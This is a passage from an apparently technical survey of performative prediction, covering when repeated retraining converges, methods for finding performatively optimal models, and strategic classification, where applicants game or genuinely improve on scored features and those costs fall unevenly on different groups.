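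Greedy deploy and lazy deploy both converge to the stable model when ε is below γ/β. Under greedy deploy, the average squared distance from the stable model falls roughly as 1/k after k deployments, the same rate as without feedback. Lazy deploy can achieve 1/k^α for any chosen α, but the number of cases to collect between deployments grows roughly as k^(1.1α). With α = 2, making ten times as many deployments cuts the error bound by a factor of 100, but the last deployment needs about 160 times as much data as the one a tenth of the way through.

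In experiments, greedy deploy generally did better when the data responded weakly to the deployed model, and lazy deploy did better when the response was strong. This is consistent with the trade-off in the theory. Each release shifts the data, and if the shift is large, it is wasteful to release a new model after training on just one more example.

### Neural networks

The 2020 theorem doesn't cover most modern models because it requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, and a neural network's loss isn't even convex in them. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoided this problem by working with predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction for any model. People also respond to predictions, so two networks with different parameters but the same predictions should produce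 the same data.

They prove that retraining converges if

√(Cε) × M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the strong convexity of the loss in the prediction, and M is the loss's maximum slope. The sensitivity ε now means that the gap between the data distributions produced by two models is at most ε times the average squared difference between their predictions. C, which is at least 1, limits how much rarer a deployment can make any kind of case than it was in the original data. When the model predicts a single yes-or-no outcome and the loss is half the squared error, M and γ are both 1, and the condition reduces to Cε < 1.

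The drawback is a stricter measure of the gap between distributions, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which becomes infinite if one model produces cases that another never produces. This excludes the credit simulation above, where each new model moved all the data points to new positions.

Mofakhami and colleagues use a different response, "resample-if-rejected". People with unfavourable predictions are more likely to be rejected, and those who are rejected draw new features from the original population. Someone might similarly edit and resubmit a post that a social media filter has blocked.

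This theorem has two limitations when applied to real neural networks. It guarantees convergence to a single set of predictions only if blending the predictions of any two allowed models gives another allowed model. Otherwise it guarantees only that retraining ends up near a stable model. It also assumes that each retraining finds the best possible fit, which nobody can ensure for a large network.

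### Keeping data from earlier rounds

Discarding old data after every deployment is often a poor choice. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the 2020 rate can't be improved for retraining on the latest data alone, because for some problems the distance shrinks no faster than (εβ/γ)^t. The distance in the one-number example shrinks at exactly this rate. They then let the deployer train on a weighted mixture of the data from all earlier rounds, which changes how retraining approaches the stable models but not which models are stable.

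Averaging the two latest datasets turns the one-number example into

θ_{t+1} = 1 + b(θ_t + θ_{t−1})/2.

Old data help most when predictions are self-negating. At b = −1.2 they damp the swings, as smaller steps did, and the forecasts now run 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51 and settle at 0.455. At b = 0.5 they slow convergence, so the fourth forecast is 1.56 instead of 1.75. They can't stop runaway growth when b is above 1.

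Khorsandi and colleagues could prove only a modest general gain. In the setting built on predictions, with C close to 1, the two-round average is guaranteed to converge when √ε × M/γ is below about 1.155, whereas ordinary retraining needs it below 1. They also proved that, under the 2020 assumptions, there are problems for which no mixture of past data can shrink the distance faster than (εβ/2γ)^t. For those problems, mixing past data can at most halve ordinary retraining's per-round factor.

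Results were better in the credit experiment, which used the resample-if-rejected response. It measured how much a fixed model's loss changed when the data reacted to its deployment. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change, especially early on, and some benefit remained after 50 rounds. Each further round of training data helped less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the number of rounds used.

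### Strong feedback

Data that the model doesn't influence also make retraining more stable. Lee and Zrnic show that if such data always make up at least a share α of the total, the factor εβ/γ shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the watch-time example with b = 1.2, if half the views came from visitors who never see the platform's ranking, the effective feedback would fall to 0.6, which is low enough for retraining to converge.

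A deployer without such data can add a penalty on large predictions. Hardt shows that this makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is, if the penalty is large enough. With ½δθ² added to the loss, the one-number example becomes

θ_{t+1} = (1 + bθ_t)/(1 + δ),

which converges when the size of b is below 1 + δ. In terms of the 2020 theorem, the penalty raises γ from 1 to 1 + δ, and the part of β that the proof uses stays at 1.

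At b = 1.2 and δ = 1, the forecasts begin 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and eventually settle at 1.25 minutes. This forecast is stable for the penalised loss, but visitors then watch for 2.5 minutes, twice as long as forecast.

Hardt argues that the penalised forecasts still point in the right direction. If b is the same for every video, they rise in proportion to quality, so the platform ranks the videos correctly. The stable point of the original loss would be useless here because at b = 1.2 its forecasts are −5 times the quality, which puts the best videos last and makes the forecast watch times negative.

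The forecasts can rank videos in the wrong order if feedback differs between videos, a case his formulas also cover. With δ = 1, a video of quality 1 and b = 1.2 gets a forecast of 1.25, while a video of quality 1.1 that gains nothing from promotion gets only 0.55.

Hardt also shows how to skip most of the retraining. Each change in the forecast is b times the last, so the service can calculate b from three successive forecasts. On the rainy road the first three forecasts are 0, 1 and −0.2, so b = (−0.2 − 1)/(1 − 0) = −1.2 and the stable forecast is 1/2.2 = 0.455. The service could deploy this forecast at once, even though further retraining would diverge. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds. If drivers' habits or the weather change meanwhile, the ratio will reflect that change as well as the effect of the forecast.

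### Mixing several models

Without special structure of this kind, finding even one stable model is hard when feedback is strong. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues showing that the problem is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the deployer choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data that the mixture produced:

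average of DPR(θ, θ) ≤ average of DPR(θ, θ') for every θ',

where both averages run over the models θ in the mixture. Such a mixture exists even when people's responses jump.

Farina and Perdomo use "no-regret" learning algorithms to find a stable mixture of models. An algorithm's regret is its total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm's average regret per round approaches zero. They prove that if a deployer runs any such algorithm for T rounds and then picks at random among the T models, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. The result holds however people respond. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret algorithm, and retraining on all the data collected so far is also one for losses such as squared error.

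The forecasts that cycled 1, 0, 1, 0 instead approach 1/2 if the forecaster retrains on every past outcome rather than only the latest. Starting from 0, they run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7. No single forecast is stable, but a mixture of 1/2 and values just below it is nearly stable.

Stability in this sense can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the platform caps its watch-time forecasts at 10 minutes, with b = 1.2. Retraining raises the forecast to 10, and only the cap stops it from growing further. Visitors then watch for 13 minutes, but 10 still counts as stable because no allowed forecast fits better.

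These mixtures can also take many deployments to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their newer method repeatedly shrinks the region left to search. For a convex loss with d parameters, it comes within a tolerance τ of stability after roughly d × log(1/τ) deployments. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 46 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about 10,000 for the general no-regret guarantee. They prove that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case. Because the number of deployments grows with d, the method is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, whose loss also isn't convex.

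Farina and Perdomo also show that if εβ/γ, the ratio in the 2020 theorem, is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single stable model. This works even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can cycle, as it does at b = −1. The result doesn't cover b = 1, where no stable forecast exists, because it requires a bounded range of parameters and those forecasts grow without limit. Their method also doesn't slow down as the ratio approaches 1. Ordinary retraining does, and at a factor of 0.99 it would need 459 rounds to reduce the distance to a hundredth of its starting value.

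## Finding the model that performs best after the world has responded

Retraining uses only the data the deployer already has. To find the performatively optimal model, the deployer also needs to know how the data would change under a different model. Both parts appear in the gradient (slope) of the performative risk:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], where z comes from D(θ).

Here ∇ means the slope with respect to θ, and p_θ(z) measures how common a case z is once θ is in use. The first term is the change in loss if the model changes and the data stay the same, which the deployer can calculate from its current records. The second term is the change in loss because a new model makes some cases more common and others rarer. The deployer can't calculate this term from a single deployment, since it would need to know how the frequency of each case changes with θ, and its records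 only show the frequencies under the current θ.

The bus company from earlier runs θ buses an hour, each bus attracts 0.75θ riders, and the loss is cost minus income. At eight buses, each carries six riders. If each bus still carried six after the company added another, the extra bus would cost about 2 more than it earned, so retraining cuts the service. But more frequent service brings 0.75 more riders to each of the eight existing buses, which adds 6 in income. The two terms are +2 and −6, so adding a bus lowers the loss and the company should expand.

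Some goals affect only the second term. Suppose a bank adds a penalty for a high default rate to its loss function. The penalty depends on the data and not directly on θ, so it adds nothing to the first term. Miller and colleagues point out that such penalties therefore don't change the stable models that retraining reaches, but they do shift the optimal model towards fewer defaults.

### When the risk curves the wrong way

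Following the slope downhill may not lead to the optimum, even when the slope includes both terms. The bus company's loss is bowl-shaped in θ for any fixed ridership, and riders respond smoothly, but its performative risk, −0.25θ², is dome-shaped. Zero buses is the worst choice, at the top of the dome. Both terms are zero there, so a company that starts there and follows the slope never moves.

Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex if the sensitivity ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge, and a condition they call mixture dominance holds. Mixture dominance concerns the data that result from deploying a weighted average of two models' parameters. Any fixed model must perform at least as well, on average, on those data as on a mixture, with the same weights, of the data that result from deploying each of the two models. The bus company meets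 the mixture dominance condition, but its sensitivity of 0.75 is above the limit of 0.5.

Convexity can also survive strong feedback. In a location-scale family, the model shifts and stretches a fixed base distribution by amounts linear in θ:

z = (Σ₀ + Σ(θ))z₀ + μ₀ + μθ,

where z₀ is a random draw from the base distribution. If the loss is also strongly convex in the data, with constant γ_z, a pure shift gives the performative risk a curvature of at least

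γ − 2εβ + γ_z s²,

where s is the smallest shift that a unit change in θ can cause. For the one-number forecasts of the previous section, all three constants are 1 and both ε and s equal the size of b. The curvature is then at least (1 − |b|)², which is never negative. So the risk is convex even at b = −1.2, where retraining diverges. The bus company gets no such help because its loss is linear in ridership, which makes γ_z zero.

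The stable model can be far from the optimal one even when the risk is convex. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the forecast affects only how much the outcome varies. Suppose the outcome averages 10 and its standard deviation equals the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 10, whose average loss (half the squared error) is 50. A forecast of 5 misses the average outcome by 5 but halves the standard deviation, so its average loss is 25.

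### Assuming a form for the response

Miller and colleagues' two-stage method needs the loss function and an assumed form for the response. They analyse the form z = z₀ + μθ, in which z₀ is the case without feedback and μ is unknown. The deployer then takes four steps:

1. Deploy n models with randomly drawn parameters, and record one case under each.
2. Estimate μ by regressing the cases on the parameters.
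3. Deploy the model θ = 0 and record n more cases, which show z₀ directly.
4. Find the θ with the lowest average loss on the simulated cases z₀ + μ̂θ, where μ̂ is the estimate of μ.

The deployer does the last step on a computer, so it can compare any number of models without releasing them. If the bus company tries four buses and then six, it sees 3 riders per bus and then 4.5. It infers a slope of 0.75, calculates a profit of 0.25θ² and chooses ten buses.

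A model with d parameters needs about d/Δ cases to come within Δ of the lowest performative risk if the assumed form of the data's response is right, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and the data have about as many dimensions as the model. Derivative-free methods, which compare the losses of slightly altered models, need about d²/Δ² cases even when the risk is convex. With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, the first approach needs about 1,000 cases and derivative-free methods need about 1,000,000, ignoring constants.

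On the credit simulator from the previous section, the two-stage method needed a few thousand cases when feedback was very weak (ε = 0.0001), while a derivative-free method was still improving after a million. Miller and colleagues also found that both were clearly more accurate than the greedy and lazy retraining methods. They took this as evidence against stable models, but slow training seems a likelier cause of the gap. At such a small ε, people barely change their features, so the stable and optimal models should be almost identical.

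At ε = 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while the derivative-free method failed despite extensive tuning. But the simulated borrowers followed exactly the linear form that the two-stage method assumes, and real borrowers may not.

Suppose riders per bus level off once the company runs six buses an hour. Its trials at four and six buses give the same results as before, so it still chooses ten. It expects a profit of 25 but makes a loss of 5, while six buses would have made a profit of 9. The company can at least detect the mistake, because it sees 4.5 riders per bus instead of the 7.5 it predicted.

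Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, describe Lin and Zrnic's result that "plugging in" an imperfect distribution map still gives a model whose performative risk is within a bounded distance of the optimum. In a simple version of the argument, losses lie between 0 and 1, and for every model the assumed and true probabilities of any event differ by at most η. The calculated risk of each model is then wrong by at most η. The calculation can understate the chosen model's risk by up to η and overstate the true optimum's risk by up to η, so the chosen model's true risk is at most 2η above the optimum. This bound is small only if the assumed form of the map is nearly right for the models the deployer might choose, including those far from any it has tried.

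Zhang and colleagues derive confidence intervals for the plug-in model. These intervals describe uncertainty about the best model under the assumed form, so if that form is wrong, even a narrow interval can exclude the true optimum.

### Estimating the missing term from successive deployments

A deployer can estimate only the local slope of the response, without assuming its form over the whole range. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) do this with performative gradient descent (PerfGD) in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. The deployer must know the general shape of the data distribution, such as a bell curve, but not how a feature f(θ) of that shape, such as the mean, depends on the model.

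PerfGD begins with H steps of ordinary repeated gradient descent, recording an estimate of f after each deployment. In every later round, it does the following:

1. Deploy θ, collect data, estimate f(θ), and average the slope of the loss to get the first term of the gradient.
2. Compare f(θ) and θ with their values in the last H deployments, and fit the slope df/dθ to the differences.
3. Use that slope and the known shape of the distribution to calculate the second term.
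4. Take a step downhill using both terms.

After trying four and six buses, the company again estimates a slope of 0.75. At six buses the two terms are 1.5 and −4.5, so with a step size of 0.5 it moves to 7.5 buses. If ridership keeps rising, it continues to ten. If ridership levels off at six buses, the new slope estimate is zero, and the company turns back and hovers around the best choice, whereas the plug-in method jumped straight to ten.

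The step size must be large enough that sampling error doesn't swamp the difference between two deployments, but small enough that the response is unlikely to curve much between them. The main theorem assumes a bell curve with fixed variance, a model with one parameter, and a convex performative risk, which excludes the bus company. Under these conditions, PerfGD gets close to a point where the slope is zero, and progress stops after roughly δ^(−4/5) rounds if the estimate of f can be wrong by δ. For δ = 0.001, that is about 250 rounds.

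A larger obstacle is that H must be at least the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand parameters would need at least a thousand earlier deployments to estimate the slope in every direction. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that later work by Izzo and co-authors suggests people react to a few summary features of a model, since hardly anyone sees its parameters. A deployer who knew which features mattered would need to estimate far fewer slopes.

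Izzo and colleagues tested PerfGD only on synthetic data. In one test, a seller set prices for five goods, and demand fell as prices rose. Full retraining kept every price at the maximum because it treats demand as fixed, in which case raising a price always increases revenue. PerfGD found the prices with the highest revenue. In a simulated contest with spammers, it cut the performative risk by about 9% compared with repeated gradient descent.

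### Learning about models without deploying them

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Each model could be treated as an option, with its performative risk as the payoff. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that this discards most of the information from a deployment, because the learner can also calculate every other model's loss on the data from D(θ), as in the test for stability.

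Let d be the distance between θ and another model θ'. Deploying θ' would move the data by at most εd, and so change its loss by at most Lεd, where L is again the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. Hence

DPR(θ, θ') − Lεd ≤ PR(θ') ≤ DPR(θ, θ') + Lεd.

The learner can discard θ' if the lower limit is above the performative risk of a model it has already tried.

In the coin example with weak feedback (ε = 0.025) and θ between 0 and 0.5, deploying the stable model, θ = 0.205, once rules out every model more than 0.025 away, which is nine-tenths of the range. A standard bandit method could not rule out any models after one trial, because the trial would measure only the risk of the model deployed, and any other model might do better.

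The inputs are the loss function and upper limits on L and ε. The method explores the models that it can't yet rule out, and narrows the ranges as data come in. It requires neither a convex risk nor a particular form of response. Its guarantee concerns the performative regret, the total extra loss from deploying models other than the optimum:

Reg(T) = sum over t = 1 to T of E[PR(θ_t)] − PR(θ_PO).

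After T deployments, ignoring constants and logarithms, Jagadeesan and colleagues bound this by

√T + T^((k+1)/(k+2)) (Lε)^(k/(k+2)).

The zooming dimension k is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. As ε approaches zero, only the √T term of the bound remains. For 1,000 deployments, √T is about 32, while a standard bandit bound with k = 10 would contain the factor T^(11/12), or about 560, even if ε were zero.

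The advantage shrinks as feedback grows. The guaranteed error of the final model falls as T^(−1/(k+2)), so at k = 10, halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments, which is impossible for a platform that releases a few dozen models a year. Underestimating ε is also dangerous, because the method may then discard the optimal model without trying it.

### What exploration costs

All three methods deploy models that the deployer expects to be imperfect. The bus company's trials at four and six buses earn 4 and 9, compared with 25 at the optimum, so their total regret is 37. A company that never explores and settles at zero buses has a regret of 25 in every period. Exploration is often worthwhile for the deployer.

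But regret measures only the deployer's loss. A bank that follows the two-stage method literally applies randomly drawn lending rules to real applicants. Some people get loans they can't repay and others are refused loans they could have repaid, and neither harm counts toward the bank's regret unless its loss function includes it. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that recording a distribution map through real deployments could be very expensive or even unethical, and they know of no work that has done it. The evidence for these methods therefore comes from theory and simulation.

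Trials also have to last long enough for people to react. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) note in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* that earlier methods for finding the optimum assumed an immediate response. If applicants take a year to adjust their finances, a bank that tests a model for a month will underestimate their response.

### Changing people while learning about them

Testing a model on a small group first limits the harm, but the group may respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model trained on such a group generalizes. In one of their examples, a navigation company tests a model on users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

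Rodemann and colleagues bound a model's excess risk when at most m of the n people in the sample change in response to the predictions at each round. Excess risk is the model's loss on the original population minus the lowest loss any allowed model could have there. One part of the bound comes from sampling error and shrinks as n grows. Another part is proportional to m/n if the earth mover's distance measures the shift, and a larger sample reduces it only if the share of people who respond also falls.

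Retraining on the same group multiplies that part by 1 + q + q² + …, with one term for each time the group has responded. The ratio q equals ε(1 + L_a), where L_a measures how much the best-fitting model changes when the data change. The sum stays below 2 if q is 0.5, but exceeds 100 after ten responses if q is 1.5.

The result is a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. A job centre that uses risk scores to assign training wants to improve many people's prospects, but the more people's prospects it changes, the less it can learn from its records about people it hasn't yet scored. In the worst case, people in the sample do what the model predicts and the wider population does the opposite. The forecasts would then look accurate for San Francisco's drivers but be wrong for the Bay Area's.

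Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) changed in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the model's loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3, of which 0.29 came from the response. This guarantee is loose, because a model that predicts 50% for everyone has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. The data contained no record of past predictions, so the researchers treated the changes as responses to a model, although no model is known to have been used. In a second, partly simulated exercise, the bound grew as the job centre assigned more people to training.

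They advise a deployer who wants the tightest guarantee to keep the first model, fitted before anyone responded, and to use the later data to estimate how many people will respond. This concerns the guarantee, and a retrained model may still perform better in practice. When the population responds too, they compare the deployed model with the best fit to the data that it produces:

DPR(θ, θ) − the lowest DPR(θ, θ') over all θ'.

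This difference is zero for every stable model, even the bus company's choice of zero buses.

The trade-off also depends on how much the deployer knows about the response. Rodemann and colleagues assume only that the response is gradual. A deployer who knows its form, as in the two-stage method, has to vary the deployed model to estimate μ.

### When only the outcome responds

The problem is much easier in Kim and Perdomo's setting, where the model affects only the outcome, through the function p*(x, ŷ). Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a kind of locality, because what happens to one student doesn't depend on anyone else's score.

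Since the mix of students stays the same and each outcome depends on one prediction, the performative risk is an average of separate problems. If the model can give any prediction to each kind of student, the deployer can choose the best ŷ for each x on its own. The coin example fits this description. At ε = 0.25, people with x = +1 have a chance of 0.575 + 0.25ŷ, and their expected squared loss is

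0.575 − 0.9ŷ + 0.5ŷ².

This is lowest at ŷ = 0.9, the optimal model's prediction, and the calculation never involves the people with x = −1.

Exploration also takes fewer deployments. In a single deployment, the forecaster could randomly give some people with x = +1 a prediction of 60% and others 80%. The outcome would occur for 72.5% of the first group and 77.5% of the second. If the response is linear, the forecaster can use this five-point difference to calculate that ε = 0.25, and then work out the risk of every possible prediction for people with x = +1. Without randomization, everyone with the same features gets the same prediction, so the forecaster can't separate the effect of the features from the effect of the prediction. The comparison of Wisconsin students on either side of a cut-off served the same purpose without randomizing anyone.

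Once the deployer knows p*, it can also change its objective without new trials. A school could look for the predictions that lead to the most graduations instead of those with the smallest error, because p* describes how students respond to predictions regardless of which objective the school chooses.

Locality fails when help is scarce. If a school has 50 tutoring places, flagging one more student takes a place from another, whose chance of graduating then depends on someone else's score. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Kim and Perdomo leave this effect out. Locality fails even more clearly for traffic forecasts, because a driver's delay depends on the forecasts other drivers received.

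## Classifying people who adapt to the classifier

Loan and job applicants can often change the features used to score them without becoming any better at repaying or at the job, unlike the students a school scores in Kim and Perdomo's example. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game with two moves.

First, an institution publishes a classifier f, a rule for accepting or rejecting people by their features. Then each person can change their features from x to x' at a cost c(x, x'). A person's best response is the change that gains them the most after its cost:

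Δ(x) = the x' with the highest f(x') − c(x, x'),

where f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. People whom the institution would accept anyway stay where they are. Others make the cheapest change that wins acceptance, provided it costs less than 1. If it costs exactly 1, they have nothing to gain, and Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues assume that they stay put.

The institution wants to accept the people who were qualified to begin with. If h(x) is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for anyone else, the institution's payoff is the share of correct decisions after everyone has responded, P(f(Δ(x)) = h(x)). This is a Stackelberg game, because one player commits to a move before the other responds. The institution's best first move is called the Stackelberg solution.

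Perdomo and colleagues show that this solution is the performatively optimal model. To sample from the distribution map, draw a person from the original population, replace x with the best response and leave the outcome alone. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, then

PR(f) = P(f(Δ(x)) ≠ h(x)) = 1 − P(f(Δ(x)) = h(x)),

so the classifier with the highest payoff has the lowest performative risk.

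### A cutoff on a single score

Suppose one applicant has each whole-number score from 0 to 100, and those with 60 or more are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.1 for each point added to their score. Applicants will therefore add up to 9 points to be accepted, losing 0.9, but not 10, because the loss would then equal the gain.

An institution that ignores gaming sets the cutoff at 60. The applicants at 51 to 59 all move up to 60, so it accepts nine unqualified people. In its new data, ten people have a score of 60, and only one of them is qualified. A cutoff of 61 would have rejected all ten, for one error instead of nine, and a cutoff of 62 would have led to two errors. Retraining therefore raises the cutoff to 61. Applicants respond to the new cutoff, and the process repeats:

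| Deployed cutoff | Applicants who move up to it | Errors at this cutoff | Errors on the same data if the cutoff were 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 to 59 | 9 | 1 |
| 61 | 52 to 60 | 8 | 2 |
| 62 | 53 to 61 | 7 | 3 |
| 63 | 54 to 62 | 6 | 4 |
| 64 | 55 to 63 | 5 | 5 |

At 64, five of the ten people at the cutoff are qualified and five are not, so raising the cutoff looks no better than keeping it. If the institution keeps its current cutoff in a tie, retraining stops there, and the institution continues to accept five unqualified people.

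An institution that anticipates how applicants will respond sets the cutoff at 69. Only applicants who start at 60 or above will reach that score, so the institution accepts every qualified applicant and nobody else.

Every whole-number cutoff from 64 to 69 is stable, but the number of errors falls from five at 64 to zero at 69. The convergence theorem, which allows only one stable model, doesn't apply here because it requires a strongly convex loss, and a count of errors isn't one. Retraining from 60 stops at 64, the first stable cutoff it reaches, which has the most errors of the six.

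Retraining can even discard a nearly perfect cutoff. With a cutoff of 70, the institution's only error is rejecting the applicant with a score of 60, who would have to pay 1 to reach 70 and so stays put. The applicants at 61 to 69 have moved to 70 and nobody below 60 has moved, so a cutoff of 60 would separate the qualified from the unqualified perfectly in these data. Retraining therefore lowers the cutoff to 60, and the climb to 64 starts again.

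### Several features

With one score, the institution only has to find the right cutoff. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues found a class of costs for which this remains true with any number of features. They call these costs separable:

c(x, x') = max(0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)).

Here c₁ depends only on where a person starts, and c₂ only on where they end up. Let m be the lowest c₂ among the sets of features that the institution accepts. A person can be accepted at a cost below 1 exactly when c₁(x) is above m − 1. Every classifier therefore amounts to a cutoff on c₁, and the institution can efficiently learn a nearly optimal one from labelled examples. For general cost functions, even approximating the optimum closely is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large problems.

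Separable costs are a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under this assumption, moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. For example, if one applicant has high grades and few books at home, and another has low grades and many books, at least one of them could take on the other's features at no cost.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made assumptions about how much a spammer would lose by making each possible change. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even with only a little gaming and large errors in these assumptions.

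### Who pays for accuracy

In the cutoff example, applicants spend 4.5 in total on gaming at each of the three cutoffs below, but different people pay it.

| Cutoff | Unqualified people accepted | Gaming cost to unqualified applicants | Gaming cost to qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 64 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 69 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

When the cutoff is 69, an applicant with a score of 60 gives up 0.9 to gain an acceptance worth 1. She was already qualified, and has to game her score only because the institution set the cutoff assuming that applicants would game theirs.

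*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted. In the example, the burden is 0 at a cutoff of 60, 0.024 at 64 and 0.110 at 69. This measure includes costs that people would refuse to incur, whereas *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the costs qualified people actually incur. At a cutoff of 70, those actual costs still total 4.5, but the burden rises to 0.134 because it also includes the cost of 1 that the applicant at 60 would need to incur but does not.

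Milli and colleagues assume that it takes more effort to look more likely to be qualified, and no effort to look less likely. They prove that, under this assumption, any classifier that is more accurate after gaming than the naive one also has a higher social burden. The institution has to raise the threshold to keep out unqualified people who game the classifier, and qualified people just below the new threshold then need extra effort to reach it.

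Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should often choose a cutoff between the naive one and the Stackelberg solution. In the example, raising the cutoff from 68 to 69 keeps out one unqualified applicant but adds 0.1 to the burden on each of nine qualified applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does. They give the example of an aid organization after a disaster. The people who need help may find it hardest to prove their need, but false claims use up scarce aid.

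### When gaming costs some groups more

Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 US credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff to guard against gaming would therefore add more to the burden on creditworthy black applicants than to the burden on creditworthy white applicants. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers assumed a fixed cost per point for raising a score.

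In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied groups that face different costs. Suppose the applicants above are group A, and group B has the same scores but a cost of 0.2 per point, perhaps because its members have less money for test preparation. Members of group B will raise their scores by up to 4 points. The right cutoff is 69 for group A and 64 for group B.

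If the institution must use the same cutoff for both groups, any cutoff from 64 to 69 leads to five errors. At 66, for example, it accepts three unqualified members of group A and rejects two qualified members of group B. Hu and colleagues prove that an institution that minimizes its errors never rejects qualified members of group A or accepts unqualified members of group B, so its errors always favour the group for whom gaming is easier.

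They also found cases in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group leaves both groups worse off. Suppose the institution considers wrong rejections slightly worse than wrong acceptances, so it sets the cutoff at 64. It then pays half of group B's costs, reducing them to 0.1 per point. Unqualified members of group B can now reach 64 too, so the institution raises the cutoff to 69 and makes no errors. If each acceptance counts as 1 and gaming costs are subtracted, group A's total falls from 41.5 to 36.5 and group B's from 39 to 36.5. The subsidy costs the institution 4.5, so the institution benefits if each of the five wrong acceptances it avoids would have cost it more than 0.9.

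This subsidy makes gaming cheaper, while *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) considers one that reduces only the cost of genuine improvement. It reports that both groups' costs, and the gap between them, fall towards zero as such a subsidy grows.

### Gaming and real improvement

So far, applicants have raised their scores without becoming more qualified. Suppose now that they raise their scores by learning, and that anyone who reaches 60 becomes qualified. At a cutoff of 60, the same nine people, who start with scores from 51 to 59, move up to 60. The institution now makes no errors, and it has 50 qualified applicants instead of 41. A cutoff of 69 also leads to no errors, but those nine people no longer have a reason to learn, and nine others who were already qualified have to do extra work.

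The best cutoff depends on whether people game the classifier or improve, but the institution sees the same scores either way. It may not be able to tell which is happening from past records. For example, children from homes with many books may do well because they read them, or because educated parents both buy books and help with homework. Both explanations fit the records, but only the first implies that a family could help its child by buying books.

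To tell gaming from improvement, the institution has to know how changing the feature would affect the outcome. That is a causal question, as Miller, Milli and Hardt stressed in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Deploying a classifier can help answer it. If only one of the ten people now at 60 does well after acceptance, the other nine were probably gaming.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) include improvement in the game by assuming that a person who moves to new features has the same chance of being qualified as people who had those features all along. This makes the problem easier to analyse, but it assumes an answer to the causal question of whether changing the features changes a person's qualification, so that a newly bought book counts as much as one that was always in the house.

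For a single score, they report that the best cutoff lies between the naive one and the Stackelberg solution for pure gaming. That ordering seems to need a further condition on how quickly the chance of being qualified rises with the score. Suppose the chance is close to zero below 60, about 60% from 60 to 69, and close to 100% from 70. The Stackelberg solution for pure gaming is 69, but when raising the score also improves a person's qualifications, 70 is better. A cutoff of 70 leads nine people to raise their scores to 70, where they are almost certain to be qualified, and the expected number of errors falls from about 4 to 0.6.

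### Making honest effort pay

An institution may want to encourage improvement as well as detect it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when an institution can do this if it sees only results, not effort. In their classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score.

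Suppose an hour of studying adds 1 point to each of two scores, and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 1.5 points to only the score it affects. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 1 point to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 0.75, so the student studies.

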